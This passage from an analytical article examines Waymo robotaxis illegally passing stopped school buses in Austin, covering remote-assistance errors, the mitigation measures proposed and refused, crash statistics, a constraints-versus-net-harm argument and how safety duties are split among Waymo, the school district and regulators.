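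Waymo told Markey that its software can reject an agent's suggestion, but in this case it did not. A safer rule would let a remote agent's answer make the car more cautious but never less. If there is a reasonable chance that the signals are on, the car should wait until the bus drives off, whatever the agent says. The wait would usually be short, but if the bus had broken down with its lights flashing, Waymo could require a second agent to agree before the car moved.

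This is the only incident in which investigators have publicly reported a wrong answer from remote staff, but they may find others. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) demanded video of any remote assistance in every incident and the criteria that remote agents use to let a car proceed.

### What Waymo could have done in the meantime

Waymo could have reduced the risk while it worked on the software. The district and Koopman proposed several ways of doing so.

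| Measure | Proposed by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Stop service during school-run hours | Austin school district | Waymo refused |
| Avoid bus routes or stops at school times | Koopman | No public sign that Waymo did this |
| Treat every stopped school bus as if children were boarding | Koopman | No public sign that Waymo did this |
| Put safety drivers in cars near school buses | Koopman | No public sign that Waymo did this |
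| Collect data on the district's buses | Waymo and the district | Done in December 2025; violations continued |

The district wanted the cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3:00 to 7:00 in the afternoon, more than eight hours of every school day, including both rush hours. Waymo told the district that it disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk. In the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked whether Waymo had stopped or planned to stop, but did not tell it to. When Waymo announced the recall on 5 December, it again said that it would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

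Waymo has accepted such limits in another case. In 2026 it recalled software that could send a car into a closed construction zone on a freeway. According to NHTSA's letter about that recall, Waymo narrowed its operational design domain by restricting freeway driving until a remedy was ready. Koopman argues that it should have done the same for stopped school buses. Closing the service for eight hours a day would have been expensive, but Waymo could have avoided particular streets for a few minutes at little cost. School districts publish their bus stops and times, and Austin's has had a bus-tracking app since 2016. If Waymo had to reduce risk as far as practicable, it would have needed a good reason to reject this narrower measure.

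Slowing down would have been a weaker safeguard than stopping. A car braking hard at 7 m/s² needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph and less than half a metre from 5 mph, not counting reaction time. But the law requires a stop, and a child can still fall under a slow car. Lower speeds are more useful where no signal warns that children may run out. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car near a school in Santa Monica, California, struck a child who had run from behind a double-parked vehicle. NHTSA opened a separate investigation, and Waymo reported minor injuries.

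### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has answered criticism over the school buses by pointing to its crash record. In its recall announcement, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), the company claimed to have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta.

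| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Injury in a pedestrian crash | 0.03 | 0.34 | 93% fewer |

The pedestrian rates are worked out from Waymo's counts: 7 crashes, compared with 93 expected of human drivers over the same distance.

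Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with NHTSA, whoever was at fault. The human figures come from police records of passenger vehicle crashes in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights them towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for reported injuries, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

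These are the company's own calculations, and Waymo acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's rate was higher than human drivers' in only one of the four cities, Austin.

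There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people, but it is of very little use for judging how they behave around school buses. A car that illegally passes a bus without hitting anyone does not add to the crash figures, so Austin's 24 violations do not appear in them. The record also combines many versions of the software, and Waymo had driven its first 100 million miles by July 2025, before the release that caused the fault.

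### Constraints or net harm

Koopman and the law professor William Widen argued in 2024 that a vehicle is safe only if it meets a set of constraints, and that a low average risk is not enough. In the school bus case, Koopman's constraint is that a robotaxi must behave at least as safely in each situation as a careful and competent human driver would. British law uses a similar standard. The argument has four main premises:

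1. A child at a bus stop has not agreed to take a risk so that other people can have safer journeys.
2. A good driving record does not excuse anyone from a clear traffic law when no emergency forces them to break it.
3. A good average can hide a situation in which the machine is much worse than a careful driver.
4. The company can keep its cars out of that situation until it has a working remedy.

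Someone who judges by net harm would reply that restricting the service can injure people too. By Waymo's figures, each million miles shifted from its cars to human drivers adds about 3.1 injury crashes. If stopping at school-run hours removed 50,000 miles a week in Austin and human drivers covered all of them, the restriction would add about 0.16 injury crashes a week and prevent 1.5 illegal passes. It would reduce injuries only if more than one pass in ten hurt somebody, and none of the passes in Waymo's recall filing injured anyone.

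Koopman answers that no court would accept this argument from a human driver who had passed dozens of buses without yet hitting a child. This is a good legal point, but it doesn't refute the calculation. A better reply is that the calculation compares only two options. A measure that avoided bus stops and removed only 500 miles of service a week, instead of 50,000, would reduce injuries even if just one pass in 1,000 hurt somebody. The calculation also counts every injury equally, although a car that hits a child on foot is likely to do more damage than an average collision. Waymo can therefore use net harm to argue against the district's eight-hour ban, but net harm gives it little reason to refuse the narrower measure.

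Another defence is that human drivers pass stopped school buses too. The district has issued more than 7,000 violations in all. Waymo received 24 with about 200 cars in Austin, or about 12 per 100 cars. Koopman compares this with around 1 per 100 cars for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate about twelve times as high. This overstates the gap, because taxis drive much further than private cars. NHTSA's early figures of two million miles a week and 2,000 vehicles imply that each Waymo car drives 1,000 miles a week, perhaps five times as far as a private car. Waymo's rate per mile would then be two or three times the human rate. The best measure would be violations per encounter with a stopped bus, and NHTSA has asked Waymo how many such encounters its cars have had.

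Human drivers also respond to punishment. The district's assistant police chief said about 98% of people ticketed in the first semester did not get a second ticket. In The Texas Tribune (2026), he said Waymo's violations continued even though it had paid each ticket on time and so knew what its cars were doing. At $300 each, 24 tickets would cost $7,200, a serious sum for a family but not for Waymo.

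The case supports Koopman and Widen's claim that a good average is not enough, because Waymo's average stayed excellent while its cars broke an important rule every week. But constraints can conflict, as they did in the August fault, when the software had one rule to stay out of a bus's way and another to remain stopped for it, and prioritized the wrong one. Somebody has to rank the constraints and decide how many failures to tolerate, since human drivers couldn't meet a standard of zero violations either. Comparing the car with a careful driver at each stopped bus gives a workable limit, which is still an average but covers only the situation that puts the child at risk.

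### Who held each duty

Waymo developed the driving system, owned the cars and ran the service, so it held most of the safety duties itself. In a robot cell, these duties are split among the manufacturer, the integrator and the employer, and safety information can get lost between them.

| Role | Main duties | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Software, monitoring, limits on service, training and tools for remote staff, recall | Corrected one fault within two months of the first known case; refused to restrict its hours |
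| Remote agents | Accurate answers to the software's questions | One agent gave a wrong answer on 12 January |
| School districts | Bus signals and safe boarding; reporting dangerous driving | Austin recorded violations, asked for a halt and lent buses for tests |
| NHTSA | Investigating defects and checking that remedies work | Asked about a halt; opened its query almost a year after the fix |
| NTSB | Finding causes and recommending changes | Still investigating when it published its preliminary account |

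The agent was responsible for the answer, but Waymo decided what the agent could see and whether one wrong answer could set the car moving. Blaming the agent alone would make them a liability sink, a person held liable for the system's design as well as their own mistake.

The Austin district had the best information about the violations, but could only issue tickets, consider legal action and ask Waymo to stop. NHTSA could fine Waymo up to $27,874 a day for failing to answer its questions, and it can seek a further recall if the remedy proves inadequate. But by the time it opened the query, children in Austin had been encountering the updated cars for almost a year. When a company files a recall, the regulator could shorten such a delay by agreeing with the company how many further incidents would trigger a restriction on service.
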